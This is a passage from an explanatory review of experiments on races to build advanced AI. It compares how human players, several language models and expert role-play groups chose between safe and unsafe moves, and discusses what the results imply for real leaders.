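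But players could switch between safe and unsafe play, and an opponent can easily beat someone who is always safe by playing unsafe once, staying half a step ahead and winning with little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore also considered two rules that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. At 10 and 60 percent, the only equilibria among the four rules involve unsafe play throughout. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other, so both stay safe.

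This rule works at 90 percent partly because losing the race can be better than winning it. Against an opponent who is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies the opponent stays half a step behind and never faces the setback. That player scores about 17 points, compared with 7 for one who is unsafe from the start.

The equilibrium holds only among those four rules. At 90 percent, a player could stay safe for four rounds, play unsafe in the fifth, when the race might end, and then return to safety. Against an opponent who starts safe and copies, this plan is worth about 61 points, compared with 59 for always staying safe. A player who thought ahead would find the better plan, and Stafford and Trager say the approach leaves out this kind of choice.

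### What people did

After the first round, people chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. With strong selection, the evolutionary model predicts 99, 98 and 2 percent at those three risk levels. People were more careful than predicted at the two lower risk levels and far more reckless at the highest.

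Fernández Domingos and Han planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups and found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later. Its higher rate is weak evidence that people responded to risk, because 69 percent of that group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The gap between the groups was not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for such differences and for paired players' influence on each other.

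The evolutionary model fits these results best when β falls from 2 to 0.01. At that value, a developer that sees another earning 50 points more has only a 62 percent chance of copying it, compared with 50 percent if success didn't matter. The model can reproduce what people did, but largely by assuming that their choices were very random.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a person would do next. The odds of a person making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe move as after a safe one. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the race with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played.

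The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but this effect was only just statistically significant. Among people who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing. The result fits the theory that a follower gambles to catch up, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

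### What AI models did

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and compared them with the 340 people. They used seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had each play against itself, and collected 60 players' records per model. They reported rates at each level of risk for five of the seven:

| Share of moves that were unsafe | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
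|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played safe more often as the risk rose, but they still played unsafe more than half the time at 90 percent risk. The two OpenAI models barely responded to risk. GPT-5-nano almost always played safe, even at 10 percent risk, where playing safe is a losing strategy.

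On average, Anthropic's models were more cautious than people. Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe in 22 percent of the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 33 percent. Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every round at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent, and its average implies that it was mostly safe at 60 percent too. If players had to stick with one choice for the whole race, this pattern would be best for the pair at every level of risk. But Opus 5 played against itself, so the result doesn't show how it would treat a less cooperative rival.

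GPT-5.4-nano's rates were close to people's, but for different reasons. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of people's moves and one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied much more. Pham and colleagues sorted each player's first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano used three of them 95 percent of the time, and almost all of the Claude models' games fell into two.

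The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A government that asked an AI model for advice about a race might therefore get an answer that mostly reflected how the government had described itself.

A model can make a plausible move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Larger models may do much better, but the results for the seven models would be more informative if each had taken the same test.

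Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of moves, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, whereas in most rational-choice models companies take more risks as competitors join. The comparison is rough because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

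### Role-playing exercises

Exercises with experts are less controlled but closer to the way governments make decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, players act as governments and companies. Facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years reported that races made the simulated world less stable and that corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change a game. These are the facilitators' impressions, and they partly reflect how dangerous the designers made AI in the game.

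RAND runs exercises in which participants act as senior American officials and advise the president during a crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. Participants first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for government support.

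Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a conflict with China more likely. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Many participants wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether an advantage would last.

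This is the most direct evidence that belief in a lasting lead affects what people recommend. But RAND didn't assign the beliefs at random, so people who already favoured confronting China may have been more likely to believe in a lasting advantage. The organisers also wrote China's part in advance, so although participants could misjudge China, it couldn't react to what they did.

Other RAND exercises are about crises rather than races. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) put 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts through ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. RAND's centre for the study of AGI has run hundreds of simulations in all, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Rich Girven, a co-author of the pandemic study,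 writes that the purpose is "not prediction but preparedness". That is a sensible aim, but it means even hundreds of runs may provide little evidence of how likely a president is to race.

### From players to presidents and chief executives

The online game differs most from a real race in who gets hurt. In the game, a setback ruins only the winner, so a cautious player can escape the danger by losing. A government that lost a real race would still be exposed to its rival's dangerous superintelligence, so it would have less reason for restraint than the players, who still chose the unsafe move more than half the time.

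The stakes were also tiny. A setback cost a winner little more than £2, and nobody in any of these studies could cause a real catastrophe. Larger stakes might make a leader more careful, or more afraid of losing. Leaders also have advisers, who may notice a mistake or tell them what they want to hear. RAND's groups imitate this better than one person at a computer does, but their members won't face the consequences of what they recommend.

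The game was easier than the real situation in other ways, because players knew the exact risk and saw their opponent's last move after every round. Governments disagree about the danger and rely on spies to find out what a rival is doing. But players couldn't talk, make a deal or expect to meet again, while American and Chinese leaders can negotiate for years and trade concessions on other subjects, and the heads of AI companies know one another.

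The finding most likely to apply to leaders is that people go fast when their opponents do. Players in many other repeated games also copy their opponents, and a government could plausibly do the same. The experiment also gives a reason to distrust precise predictions that assume rational play. People who had passed a test on the rules were as reckless at 90 percent risk as at 60 percent, although the best strategy had changed. Leaders could make mistakes of similar size, but the experiment can't show whether they would be too bold or too cautious.

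None of these experiments tested whether expecting a permanent lead makes people race harder, because the prize was always 100 points and every race ended when someone won the prize. Researchers could test this by letting some winners keep an advantage in later races and having other winners start level with their rivals again.
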